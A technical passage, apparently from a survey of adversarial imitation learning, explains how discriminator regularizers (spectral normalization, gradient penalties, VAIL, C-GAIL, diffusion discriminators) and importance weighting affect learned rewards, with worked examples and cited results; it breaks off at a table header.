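The drawback is that the score no longer estimates the density ratio. An ideal discriminator with this loss gives +1 to whatever the expert produces more often than the policy, and −1 to whatever the policy produces more often, so nearly all of a poor policy's samples would score −1. A real network can still rank these samples, but only because it tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs.

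*Understanding electricity consumption behaviour through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cofler, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues, 2026) uses AIRL to infer what drives the electricity use of Italian households. To restrain the discriminator, it combines a hinge loss with smoothed labels, spectral normalization, dropout, input noise and a gradual increase in the learning rate. AIRL's derivation treats the logit as a log density ratio, so the hinge loss weakens the theoretical case for interpreting what AIRL learns as the households' reward. The results come from the whole combination, so they provide little evidence about the effect of any one restraint.

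### Limits on how fast the output can change

A gradient penalty discourages the discriminator from changing its output abruptly between similar inputs. In the version that Orsini and colleagues tested, training adds this term to the loss:

λ · (‖∇f(x̂)‖ − k)², where x̂ = ε·x_E + (1 − ε)·x_π.

Here f is the logit, and x̂ is a random blend of an expert sample x_E and a policy sample x_π, with ε drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. With k = 0, the penalty discourages any slope, and with k = 1 it favours a slope of 1. Some implementations apply the penalty to D instead of the logit. The slope of D is the slope of the logit multiplied by D(1 − D), which is about 0.0003 at a logit of −8, so a penalty on D with k = 0 hardly affects a saturated discriminator.

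Spectral normalization strictly limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change between samples. It divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, the most by which the matrix can stretch an input. With common activation functions such as ReLU, the logits of two samples then can't differ by more than the distance between the samples. The discriminator therefore can't switch abruptly from confidently labeling samples as the policy's to confidently labeling them as the expert's. If the policy's samples lie at different distances from the expert's, the closer ones tend to score higher.

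Both methods depend on the scale of the inputs. If two normalized hand positions differ by 0.1, spectral normalization allows their logits to differ by at most 0.1, even if the hand grasps the cup in one position and misses it in the other. Irrelevant measurements also count toward the distance as much as relevant ones.

The same slope limit makes it possible to drop the classifier's probabilities. Wasserstein adversarial imitation trains a "critic" to score expert samples as far above policy samples as the slope limit allows. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) describes the method as using the critic's score directly as the reward. Suppose all expert samples lie at one point and two policy samples lie 4 and 6 units away on the same side. An ideal classifier gives both D = 0, while an ideal critic scores them 2 apart. But the zero point of the critic's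 scores is arbitrary, so their sign can bias episode length.

Weight decay limits the slope indirectly by shrinking the network's weights a little at every step. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, which makes it harder for the network to memorize individual demonstrations. Both methods also weaken features that the reward needs.

### Noise on the inputs

Adding random noise to the discriminator's inputs makes the expert and policy distributions overlap, even when the original samples are separate. Suppose all expert samples lie at one point and all policy samples at another, 4 units away. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, the ideal logit at the policy's point is −4²/2 = −8. Doubling the standard deviation raises the logit to −2, but it also hides differences between samples that are much smaller than 2 units.

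*Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning* reports that adding noise to the expert data helped training converge, especially with few demonstrations. Adding the same noise to the policy's samples too is safer. If only the expert's samples are noisy, the discriminator can use the noise to tell them from the policy's, and the policy earns reward for imitating the noise.

The amount of noise is hard to choose because noise that suits an early policy may be too strong for a later one. Cofler and colleagues let the network learn the amount during training, but the classification loss pushes the noise toward zero unless something else counteracts this.

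### VAIL and the information bottleneck

*Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to adjust the noise automatically. Its imitation method, VAIL, limits how much information about a sample reaches the classifier. An encoder network maps each sample x to the means μ(x) and standard deviations σ(x) of 128 normal distributions. During training, VAIL draws a random code z from these distributions and passes only z to the classifier.

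A network could defeat ordinary noise on its internal values by making those values much larger. VAIL prevents this by charging for information. For each sample, it calculates the KL divergence between the code's distribution and a standard normal distribution:

KL(x) = ½ · Σ_j (μ_j² + σ_j² − 1 − log σ_j²)

This is zero if every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1, in which case the code contains nothing about x. It grows as the means move away from zero or the noise shrinks. Its average over all samples is an upper bound on the mutual information between x and z, which measures how much the code reveals about the sample. VAIL minimizes

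classification loss + β · (average KL − I_c),

where I_c is the information limit, 0.5 in all the imitation experiments. After each update of the network, the multiplier β changes too:

β ← max(0, β + α · (average KL − I_c)), with α = 0.00001.

If too much information gets through, β rises and increases the penalty on information. It falls again when the average KL drops below the limit. Peng and colleagues also tried fixed values of β, but the adaptive version did best. A small fixed β gave the same performance as GAIL, and a large one sped up early learning but led to a worse final policy.

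As a simplified example of how strong a limit of 0.5 is, suppose the encoder uses one number, with a mean of +0.80 for every expert sample, −0.80 for every policy sample, and a standard deviation of 0.61 for both. The KL divergence is then 0.5. The noisy codes overlap so much that the best classifier is right only about 90% of the time, and its logits at the two means are +3.4 and −3.4. The policy's reward applies GAIL's formula to the mean code, without noise. Peng and colleagues note that perfect classification requires one bit of information, so a limit below one bit prevents it. One bit is 0.69 in natural logarithms, which most implementations use.

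"Variational Discriminator Bottleneck" tested VAIL on a simulated humanoid that had to copy each motion from a single motion-capture clip of about 100 samples. The table gives the average joint rotation error in radians. The last row is for training with a reward hand-designed for the task.

| Method | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
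| GAIL with input noise | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| GAIL with gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| VAIL | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| VAIL with gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Hand-designed reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Each method had only three training runs, but VAIL's lead over GAIL is large on the acrobatic skills. VAIL also learned to run by imitating a video of a simulated character, while GAIL and a reward based on pixel differences failed. In image generation, however, training tended to diverge when Peng and colleagues combined the bottleneck with spectral normalization.

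The bottleneck cannot replace removing an input by hand. Removing the gripper's colour prevents the discriminator from using it, however well colour identifies the expert. The bottleneck limits only how much information the encoder keeps, and the classification loss favours keeping whatever best separates the sources. If colour separates them best, the encoder may keep colour and discard the robot's movements. In the video test, the discriminator did respond mainly to the area around the character, but the character's motion was probably also the best clue there.

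### The 2021 comparison of regularizers

Orsini and colleagues at Google ran the largest comparison of these restraints, training more than 500,000 agents. They varied over 50 settings at random, including four reinforcement learning algorithms and seven regularizers. Five of the ten tasks were simulated locomotion. In the others, a simulated hand had to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. The door and hammer tasks each had two versions, one with demonstrations from people and one with demonstrations from trained controllers. Each task had 11 demonstrations, and the discriminator received only every twentieth step.

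Orsini and colleagues scored each run by its average return throughout training, which favours fast learning. They then took the 95th percentile of the scores for each option. This is roughly the score someone could expect from the best of 13 random configurations, so it suits a reader who has time for limited tuning.

Spectral normalization did best overall. Gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay were close behind and about equal. Dropout and weight decay are standard in supervised learning but had rarely been used in adversarial imitation. Dropout worked best at unusually high rates, removing half of the inputs and three quarters of the hidden values. The best weight-decay coefficient was 10, also far above normal values, but at the best learning rate of 0.00003 this shrinks the weights by only 0.03% per step.

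On the four easiest locomotion tasks, training did very well without any explicit regularizer. This contradicts *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, which holds that limiting the reward's local slope is indispensable when training reuses old samples. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because without a regularizer inside the network, the best discriminator learning rate was 0.000001, 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. Orsini and colleagues suspect that such slow learning itself acts as a regularizer.

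The source of the demonstrations mattered more than the small differences between the leading regularizers. With human demonstrations, regularization helped more, and smaller discriminators with lower learning rates did better. The logit reward did best with demonstrations from trained controllers, while GAIL's formula did best with human ones. Orsini and colleagues suggest that GAIL's formula works better when the agent can't match the demonstrations exactly, because the Jensen-Shannon divergence has an upper limit, unlike the reverse KL divergence. The log D reward did slightly worse than the logit and GAIL's formula, and FAIRL did much worse.

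Only two tasks had human demonstrations, so these last findings are tentative. The study also used small networks and numerical states, and its best discriminator had a single hidden layer of 64 units. Its ranking is a reasonable starting point for similar control tasks, but not for camera images or text. Even for control, GAIL's formula collapsed under spectral normalization in the later DAIL experiments.

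### Pulling the output towards one half

Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, treat the whole training loop as a control problem and describe the policy and discriminator with differential equations. They find that training would not stay at the goal, where the policy equals the expert and D = 1/2, because GAIL's original objective includes a bonus for random actions that keeps pushing the policy away from the expert. Removing the bonus would fix this in the equations, but the policy would explore less.

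Their remedy adds a term for the policy and another for the discriminator. With both, they prove that training converges if it starts close enough to the goal, in a simplified setting where each episode lasts one step. The term for the policy requires the expert's action probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The usable method, C-GAIL, therefore keeps only the discriminator's term and has no such guarantee:

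(k/2) · (D − 1/2)²

This term does not always prevent saturation. For a fully separated policy sample, the total loss is −log(1 − D) + (k/2)(D − 1/2)², which is lowest at D = 0 for any k up to 2. With k = 1, the term only halves the push towards lower logits once D is near zero. With k = 10, the minimum moves to D = 0.35. Luo and colleagues tested k = 0.1, 1 and 10, and all three generally reached the expert's return sooner and with smaller swings than GAIL. With k = 0.1 or 1, the term does not limit the logits, so the benefit must come from damping the training loop.

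C-GAIL mainly makes training more stable. On five simulated robots with four demonstrations each, adding the term to DAC made training up to five times as fast, and on the Ant task it reduced the swings in return by a factor of about ten. The gains in final return over plain GAIL were smaller. Return on Ant rose from 2,087 to 2,411, about the same as the expert's 2,408, but the other four robots gained at most about 4%.

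### Diffusion models as discriminators

Another line of work changes the network instead of adding a restraint. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in a noisy sample. *Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2024), or DRAIL, turns such a model into a discriminator. The model makes one prediction with the label "expert" and one with the label "policy". If the error is L_E under the first label and L_π under the second, then

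D = σ(L_π − L_E).

A sample counts as expert-like if the "expert" label makes its noise easier to predict. *SD2AIL* (2025) uses a simpler formula, the average of e^(−L) over several noise levels, where L is the prediction error.

*Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (2024) suggests that using a diffusion model as the discriminator might reduce overfitting because the model has to predict a whole pattern of noise, rather than one number like an ordinary discriminator. The model still needs retraining alongside the policy. Otherwise, the policy could find states where the noise is easy to predict but which look nothing like the expert's.

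DRAIL's experiments cover navigation, manipulation and locomotion, and plots of its learned reward look smoother than GAIL's. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) adopted DRAIL for robot movement because it overfits less. But DRAIL's sigmoid can still saturate if the two errors differ greatly. The loco-manipulation paper and *SD2AIL* also keep GAIL's reward formula, which is nearly flat for poor samples.

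### Using estimated densities when demonstrations are few

With very few demonstrations, there may be a better target for D than one half. Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, pull the discriminator towards a separate estimate of the correct answer. Their discriminator compares a few expert demonstrations with a million others of unknown quality. For each source, they fit a simple density model to the states and train a policy by cloning. Multiplying the state density by the policy's action probability gives estimates p_E and p_S for a state-action pair. The extra loss is

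λ · (D − p_E/(p_E + p_S))².

The weight λ shrinks during training because the estimates are rough and help most at the start. The discriminator's loss on evaluation data fell faster and more steadily with the term than without it, especially with few expert demonstrations. Unlike the target in label smoothing, this target can differ between poor samples.

Yoon and Seo use the discriminator to weight samples for behaviour cloning, so the result does not show that the term improves a reinforcement learning reward. Their full method outperformed GAIL, but it also updates the policy differently. Density models of this kind are also hard to fit to images or text.

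### When to choose another kind of reward

A discriminator may not be worth all this tuning. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (Li, Hutter and Krause, 2025) compares discriminator-based rewards with rewards that directly measure the distance to a demonstration. At each moment, such a distance-based reward compares the robot's joint positions, speeds and hand or foot positions with those in the matching frame of the recording. Because there is no classifier to saturate, the robot receives detailed feedback even when it is far from the demonstration. Li and colleagues point out that saturation is especially harmful on rough terrain and in manipulation, where useful exploration is already rare. They also warn that a policy may learn only a few of the demonstrated movements if those are enough to fool the discriminator.

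On the humanoid, the hand-designed distance-based reward beat VAIL on four of the five skills. For copying one known motion precisely, a distance-based reward is the simpler choice.

A reward based on distance from a reference motion needs a matching frame. With a large, unsorted collection of motions, someone has to decide which recording the robot should be following and how far along it should be. A discriminator avoids this by judging short excerpts, typically two to eight frames, against the whole collection. It also lets the robot depart from any one recording when the task requires it, such as when stepping around an obstacle. A distance-based reward also cannot be used without a sensible measure of distance, as the failure of the pixel-based reward in Peng and colleagues' video test shows. Li and colleagues conclude that neither approach is better in general.

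### Confidence and relevance

None of the restraints in this section specifies which features the discriminator should use. Suppose the logit is 5z + s, where z is an irrelevant clue and s measures the quality of the movement. A restraint that halves both terms lowers the discriminator's confidence, but z still has five times the weight of s. Zhu and Wang's robot-arm policy did not improve when weaker discriminator training removed the saturation. Spectral normalization did not solve the lifting task that led to TRAIL, in which some blocks were irrelevant. If the reward ranks samples by the wrong feature, the discriminator's inputs or training data need to change.

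### An order for trying the restraints

The restraints at the top of the table require little extra work or have the best evidence, while those at the bottom most directly flatten the differences in score between poor samples. It is best to add one restraint at a time and retune the discriminator's learning rate after each, since Orsini and colleagues found that the best rate depends on the regularizer. A restraint is worth keeping if it improves the ranking of the policy's samples, even if the discriminator's accuracy falls.

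| Order | Restraint | Most useful when | Sign that it is too strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lower learning rate or fewer updates | The discriminator saturates within a few steps | A new discriminator separates the current samples far better |
| 2 | Spectral normalization or gradient penalty | Similar samples get very different logits | Clearly good and clearly bad samples get nearly equal logits |
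| 3 | Weight decay or dropout | Accuracy is much higher on training data than on new data | Accuracy falls on both |
| 4 | Input noise on both sources | Tiny measurement differences reveal the source | Small movements that decide success no longer affect the logit |
| 5 | VAIL | Inputs are complex and no fixed amount of noise works | Nearly all samples get the same code, and accuracy stays near 50% while the policy is still poor |
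| 6 | C-GAIL's penalty | The policy's return keeps swinging up and down | D stays near 0.5 although the policy is clearly worse than the expert |
| 7 | Label smoothing or hinge loss | A few extreme scores dominate the updates | Most of the policy's logits sit at the limit, such as −2.20, or just past the margin |

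## Importance weighting when samples come from the wrong distribution

A discriminator learns the density ratio between the two sets of samples it trains on, but these are not always the sets that the reward should compare. The stored samples may come from earlier versions of the policy, or the demonstrations may show different scenes from those in which the policy practises. Importance weighting changes how much each sample counts in the loss, so that the available samples can be used in place of samples from the right distribution. Unlike a gradient penalty or weight decay, it can remove the influence of one feature without affecting the others. However, a few samples may end up with most of the weight.

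### How a weight changes the logit

Suppose training needs the average of a loss l over a distribution p, but the samples come from another distribution, q. Multiplying each sample's loss by p/q gives the right average because q cancels:

Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · l(x) = Σ p(x) · l(x)

For example, a kind of sample that makes up 10% of the data but should make up 30% gets a weight of 3.

In the discriminator's loss, let each expert sample have a weight w_E(x), and let each sample from the other source, q, have a weight w_q(x). The share of the loss that belongs to x is then proportional to

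−w_E · ρ_E · log D − w_q · q · log(1 − D).

This has the same form as the unweighted loss, so the ideal logit is

log(ρ_E/q) + log w_E − log w_q.

Weighting a sample shifts the ideal logit there by the logarithm of the weight. For example, doubling the weight of an expert sample raises the logit by log 2, or about 0.69. The same rule holds for the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of responses if the weight of each pair is the product of the two responses' weights.

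Unequal class sizes are the simplest case. With 1,000 expert samples and 9,000 policy samples, every logit is too low by log 9, or 2.20. Giving each expert sample a weight of 9 or adding 2.20 to the logit after training corrects this. GRPO cancels the constant if the logit is the reward, but the constant matters for GAIL's formula and for tasks that end early.

A replay buffer causes a less harmless error. This is a store of samples from earlier policies, which training reuses to save practice. A discriminator that trains against a buffer B estimates

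log(ρ_E/ρ_B) = log(ρ_E/ρ_π) + log(ρ_π/ρ_B).

The second term is positive for anything the current policy does more often than earlier policies did. It works like momentum, rewarding the policy for continuing to change in the same direction.

In the earlier example with two actions, the expert chooses A 80% of the time. Suppose the policy has moved from choosing A 20% of the time to 90%, and the buffer holds equal numbers of samples from both stages, so 55% of them are A. The policy now chooses A too often, and the correct logits are −0.12 for A and +0.69 for B. Training the discriminator on the buffer instead gives +0.37 for A and −0.81 for B, so the reward encourages the policy to choose A even more often. Weighting the buffer's samples by ρ_π/ρ_B, which is 1.64 for A and 0.22 for B, restores the correct logits.

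### Cancelling an added feature

The same rule can remove the effect of an added feature z, which adds log[p_E(z|s)/p_π(z|s)] to the logit. Weighting each expert sample by p_π(z|s)/p_E(z|s) subtracts this term and leaves log[ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s)], the ratio based on s alone. This result is derived from the weighting identity, not from an experiment.

If z is a separate input, deleting it ideally has the same effect as weighting and wastes no data. Weighting is useful for features that can't simply be deleted, such as lighting that changes every pixel of a camera image. It is also useful when z describes a scene that the policy can't influence, and the discriminator needs that scene as context. The weight ρ_π(z)/ρ_E(z) then leaves log[ρ_E(s|z)/ρ_π(s|z)], which compares the expert and the policy within the same scene. If z were deleted, the discriminator couldn't reward reaching left specifically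 when the cup is on the left.

In the ideal case, subtracting the unwanted term after training would give the same reward as weighting the loss. A real network may behave differently, because an easy clue like z can keep it from learning much about s. Weighting the loss makes z useless for separating the sources, so the network has to use s.

Suppose z occurs in 90% of expert samples and 10% of policy samples, whatever the state. Expert samples with z then get a weight of 1/9, and those without z get a weight of 9. Of 100 demonstrations, the 90 with z have a total weight of 10, and the 10 without z have a total weight of 90. The effective sample size is

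(Σw)²/Σw² = 100² / (90 · (1/9)² + 10 · 9²) = 10,000/811 ≈ 12.

The discriminator now learns what the expert does mostly from ten demonstrations, which it can easily memorize.

Splitting the correction between expert and policy samples reduces the effective sample size less than applying it all to one source. Expert samples get the square root of the original weight, and policy samples get the inverse of that square root, so the two corrections add up to the full correction in the logit. In the example, expert samples get weights of 1/3 and 3, and policy samples get 3 and 1/3. The table shows the effective sample size for 100 demonstrations.

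| Share with z, expert and policy | Weights with and without z | Effective size, expert weighted | Effective size, both weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 0.43 and 2.33 | 57 | 84 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.11 and 9 | 12 | 36 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.01 and 99 | 1 | 4 |

Another option is to weight only the policy's samples. This reduces their effective sample size by the same factor as in the third column, but the policy can produce more samples, while demonstrations are usually scarce. Correcting several features at once shrinks the effective sample size quickly. With two independent features like the one in the second row, weighting the expert's samples would leave an effective sample size of about 1.5 out of 100.

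The method works only under three conditions. First, the two sources must overlap. If z appears in every demonstration but in no policy sample, all the expert weights are zero and no demonstrations remain to train on.

Second, the weights must be accurate, because any error in them shifts the logit directly. If the feature z takes few values and doesn't depend on the state, counting how often each value occurs in the training data is enough, though the counts need updating as the policy changes. If z depends on the state, the weights require an estimate of p(z|s) for both sources, usually from another classifier, which can also saturate.

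Third, z must be something the policy should not be judged on. If z means "the gripper is holding the cup", the weights cancel the extra reward for picking it up.

### Noise levels in a diffusion sampler

The closest published parallel, *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bourdrez, Vérine and Cappé, 2026), uses the same arithmetic in the opposite direction. It trains a policy to control an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in steps. The policy adjusts settings during this process, and in one version it can send the image back to a higher noise level for another attempt. A state consists of the unfinished image x and its noise level σ. The expert samples are real images with artificial noise added, so they contain no information about how long to spend at each level.

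The discriminator trains on noise levels drawn uniformly for both expert and policy samples, which removes any difference in how often the two visit each level. Its output therefore estimates p_E(x|σ)/p_π(x|σ). But the reward should depend on how much time the policy spends at each level, so Bourdrez and colleagues multiply the ratio by w_E(σ)/w_π(σ). They measure w_π, the share of steps the policy spends at each level, from its own runs. They choose the expert's share w_E themselves, with extra weight on the final, noise-free state. If the policy spends 20% of its steps at a level to which w_E assigns 10%, the correction lowers the logit of every state at that level by 0.69.

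These weights are easy to estimate because they depend on one variable, which has at most 20 values in the version that can go back. Elsewhere in the same project, Bourdrez and colleagues reused whole runs for several policy updates, weighting each run by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. The high variance made training unstable, so they switched to an update that limits how far these ratios can move. Their results come from the whole method, so they don't show how much the noise-level correction contributes.

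### Keeping large weights under control

Three adjustments limit the variance that large weights cause, but each leaves part of the original mismatch in place. Clipping caps each weight at a limit. Flattening raises every weight to a power η between 0 and 1. The third method divides the target distribution p by a mixture of p and the source distribution q, giving the weight p/(αq + (1 − α)p), which cannot exceed 1/(1 − α). *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) combines the last two.

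The next table applies each adjustment to the example's 100 demonstrations. The last column gives the remaining difference in logit between a sample with z and an otherwise identical sample without it.

| Adjustment | Weight with z | Weight without z | Effective size | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1 | 1 | 100 | 4.39 |
| Flattening, η = 0.5 | 0.33 | 3 | 36 | 2.20 |
| Clipping at 3 | 0.11 | 3 | 18 | 1.10 |
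| Mixture, α = 0.9 | 0.12 | 5 | 15 | 0.68 |
| Full weights | 0.11 | 9 | 12 | 0 |

When the weights take only two values, all the methods give the same trade-off between effective sample size and remaining difference, because both depend only on the ratio between the weights. The methods differ when the weights take many values. Clipping fully corrects ordinary samples and leaves an error only in the extreme ones. Flattening leaves the same fraction, 1 − η, of the unwanted term in every logit. The mixture barely changes the correction for small weights but weakens it increasingly as the weights grow. Rescaling the weights to an average of 1 after any of these steps prevents an accidental shift like the one caused by unequal class sizes.

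### A reward model that follows the policy

Ackermann and colleagues applied flattened weights to reinforcement learning from human feedback. There, a reward model learns from people's preferences between pairs of responses that the initial language model wrote. As training changes the policy, its responses look less and less like those pairs, and the reward model becomes less accurate. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model on the same pairs, with each pair weighted by how much more likely the current policy π_i is to write both responses than the initial policy π_1:

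w = π_i(y_1|x) · π_i(y_2|x) / [π_1(y_1|x) · π_1(y_2|x)]

Importance weighting needs no new responses or labels. A language model gives every response a probability above zero, so the condition of overlapping support formally holds. But the bound on the estimation error grows in proportion to the largest weight, and the weights, which are probability ratios, can be extremely large for long texts.

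Importance weights serve a different purpose in a reward model trained on preferences than in a discriminator. Which of two responses people prefer doesn't depend on which policy wrote them, so a reward model flexible enough to represent those preferences everywhere would need no weights if it had unlimited data. The weights only help a limited model focus on the responses that now matter. A discriminator's target is itself a ratio of frequencies, so even a perfect discriminator with unlimited data would learn the wrong ratio from unweighted samples of the wrong policy.

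In a small test problem with two-dimensional actions, retraining with full weights brought the policy close to the optimum in three rounds, while ordinary training stalled. For language models, Ackermann and colleagues used η = 0.001 and α = 0.9, which comes close to using no weights. With these settings, a pair that is e^100 times less likely under the current policy still has a weight of about 0.9.

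The method nevertheless improved the results. The win rate was the share of summaries that a large public reward model, used in place of human judges, scored above a reference summary. With a 1-billion-parameter model and three random seeds, the win rate was 62.9% for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and 73.6% after three stages of training with reweighted reward models. In a separate test where GPT-4.1 nano provided both the labels and the final judgements, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

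Each new stage also moves the reference point of a penalty that keeps the policy close to an earlier version of itself, and much of this gain seems to come from that change. In a comparison with one seed, PPO won 59.6% of the time, and moving the reference point while keeping the old reward model raised this to 67.5%. Adding the reweighted reward model gave 68.6% after two stages and 71.7% after three. Exponents between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates from 70.0% to 74.4%, with no clear trend. The study is good evidence for training in stages, but weak evidence that the importance weights matter at this scale.

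### Old samples in robot training

Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), which added absorbing states, is the best-known method that omits importance weights. It trains both its discriminator and its policy on a replay buffer of everything the robot has done during training. This reduced the practice needed by a factor of about ten on average. GAIL could need as many as 25 million steps to converge, far too many for most physical robots.

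Kostrikov and colleagues give the correct loss, which weights each buffer sample by ρ_π/ρ_B, but omit the weights in practice. They give three reasons: the two densities are hard to estimate, the weighted updates might have high variance, and the algorithm works well without the weights. Two details of DAC probably help. It recalculates the reward with the latest discriminator each time it samples from the buffer, so the policy doesn't train on outdated rewards. It also uses a gradient penalty, because a discriminator trained on a buffer easily overfits.

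Good importance weights are hard to obtain. The ratio of two policies' probabilities for a whole run is easy to calculate because the environment's probabilities cancel, leaving only the product of the action-probability ratios. But this product varies more as runs get longer. If the average squared weight for a single step is 1.01, which corresponds to two nearly identical policies, the effective sample size is 1.01^(−100), or 37%, of the actual number for runs of 100 steps and only 0.005% for runs of 1,000. The ratio for single state-action pairs varies much less, but it depends on how often each policy visits a state, for which there is no known formula. A second classifier could estimate this ratio by comparing fresh samples with the buffer, but it would need many of the fresh samples that the buffer is meant to save.

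Later work often follows DAC's example. *Learning from Guided Play* (Ablett, Chan and Kelly, 2021) also states the weighted loss and then omits the weights, although its buffer mixes samples from policies for several tasks. The buffer's distribution can therefore differ from that of any one policy even if none of the policies has changed recently.

Theory partly supports leaving the weights out. In *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, Chen, Giammarino and colleagues (2024) prove that training still converges without weights if the discriminator reuses samples only from recent policies. The number of these policies must grow more slowly than the square root of the number of training rounds. Within that limit, the benefit of more data outweighs the error from old samples. The result doesn't cover a buffer that holds the whole history of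 training, as DAC's does.

### Guided cost learning

The earlier *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) keeps the importance weights. It infers a cost c(τ) for each trajectory τ, assuming the expert produces trajectories with probability e^(−c(τ))/Z. The constant Z, which makes the probabilities sum to one, is the sum of e^(−c(τ)) over all possible trajectories. Guided cost learning estimates Z from the robot's own attempts by averaging e^(−c(τ))/q(τ), where q(τ) is the probability that the robot's controller produces τ. The controllers are linear-Gaussian, so q(τ), and therefore the weights, can be calculated.

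The attempts come from every controller used so far, and the method takes q to be the average of all their densities. This prevents many extreme weights. Suppose the latest controller produces a trajectory that has a density of only 0.001 under that controller but 0.5 under an earlier one. Dividing by the first density alone would give a factor of 1,000, while dividing by the average of the two gives about 4.

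Finn, Levine and Abbeel tested the weights on a simulated point mass with a known trajectory distribution. With the weights, the method came close to both the mean and the spread of the expert's trajectories, but without them it found about the right mean and greatly overestimated the spread, so the learned cost allowed larger deviations than the expert would make. The demonstrations also needed weights, and a rough Gaussian estimate of their density was good enough, giving a KL divergence of 273 from the true distribution, compared with 231 for the exact density.

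Importance weights can't make up for missing samples. On a real robot pouring almonds into a cup, guided cost learning achieved 84.7%, while an older weighted method that drew all its samples from one fixed distribution achieved 10%. The important difference was that guided cost learning kept moving its controller, and therefore its samples, towards low-cost trajectories.

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, prove that this method is equivalent to training a discriminator of the form

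D = p̃/(p̃ + q), with p̃ = e^(−c)/Z.

Only p̃ is learned, since q is the known density of the samples. The ideal p̃ is the expert's density no matter which controllers produced the samples, so using the right q in the formula corrects for old samples without reweighting the discriminator's loss. The paper also explains why adding demonstrations to the robot's samples steadies the estimate of Z. When the two are mixed in equal shares, the weight becomes p̃/(½p̃ + ½q), which cannot exceed 2. This is the mixture method from the table, with α = 0.5.

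### Boosting with a weighted buffer

*Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces AILBoost, which avoids the density problem by requiring a weighted collection of policies, rather than a single policy, to match the expert. Boosting combines many weak learners into a strong one, and here the weak learners are the successive policies. At the start of each episode, the system picks one policy at random according to the weights and runs it until the episode ends.

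Each new policy gets weight α, and the weights of all older policies are multiplied by 1 − α. With α = 0.1, a policy from 20 rounds ago counts 12% as much as the newest. The discriminator trains on all stored samples with these weights, and its ideal reward is log(ρ_E/ρ_C), where ρ_C is the occupancy measure of the whole collection. The weighting requires no density estimates, since each sample's weight depends only on which policy produced it.

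The reward in the earlier example misleads a single policy, but it is correct for the collection. If the stored policies together choose A 55% of the time and the expert chooses it 80% of the time, adding a policy that almost always chooses A brings the collection closer to the expert.

Chang and colleagues tested AILBoost on five simulated control tasks with three random seeds. It did better than DAC on every summary measure and consistently matched the expert with a single demonstration. Its lead over DAC was largest on the harder tasks, such as making a humanoid stand. On two tasks with camera images, it matched or beat DAC. AILBoost also did much better than ValueDICE, which rewrites the objective so that it needs only expert samples and the policy's starting states. ValueDICE's estimates are unbiased only in environments without randomness.

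Chang and colleagues attribute AILBoost's advantage over DAC to proper weighting. But AILBoost also uses a different discriminator loss and a collection of policies instead of one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting. Storing many policies also takes memory, although Chang and colleagues suggest keeping only the latest few because the others have tiny weights.

### Persistent negatives

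Ma and colleagues deliberately keep old samples without importance weights. Their method modifies GAD, which trains the discriminator only on the language model's latest responses. They argue that this makes the reward unstable. If the model stops giving one kind of bad answer for a few updates, the discriminator no longer trains on that kind and may fail to penalize it when it returns.

They therefore store past comparisons in a pool, each with a prompt, the expert's response and the model's response. Half of every discriminator batch comes from this pool. The old comparisons replace fresh ones, so training the discriminator takes no more compute than before. Only the discriminator is trained on them, and GRPO still updates the policy on fresh responses. The pool holds 4,096 comparisons from the most recent 16 steps, out of about 750 in training, so the old responses come from policies close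 to the current one.

A language model gives the probability of any response, so the importance weights could be calculated. But using them would defeat the purpose of the pool, because the reward would again be the one for the latest policy alone. In the paper's example, the expert chooses A 80% of the time and the policy 20%, so the ideal gap between the scores of A and B is log 16, or 2.77. If the pool contains A and B equally often, averaging its probabilities with the policy's gives 0.35 for A and 0.65 for B, and the gap falls to log 7.43, or 2.01. A still scores higher, but a sudden shift in the policy changes the reward less.

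With only two possible scores, the smaller gap makes no difference to GRPO's advantages. The pool matters when it changes the order or relative spacing of three or more scores, or when it makes the scores less noisy. The pool can also put the scores in the wrong order. If the policy in the example had already shifted to choosing A 90% of the time, A should score 0.81 below B, but with the same pool it would score 0.54 above B.

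Ma and colleagues state when the trade is worthwhile. The average squared error of the reward is the sum of its variance, meaning how much it would differ between repeated training runs, and its squared bias. The pool lowers the error if

reduction in variance > (bias from the pool)².

In the example, the squared bias averaged over the policy's own responses is 0.094, so the pool helps if it reduces the variance by more than that. The theorem assumes that the pool reduces the variance, which is plausible when policies change slowly but not guaranteed. It also assumes that training on fresh responses alone gives an unbiased reward.

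The experiments used two student models, three AI judges, four test sets and three paired training seeds. The table shows the average over the test sets. A score of 50 again means the answer received the same grade as the reference answer.

| Student | Judge | Before distillation | GAD | With persistent negatives |
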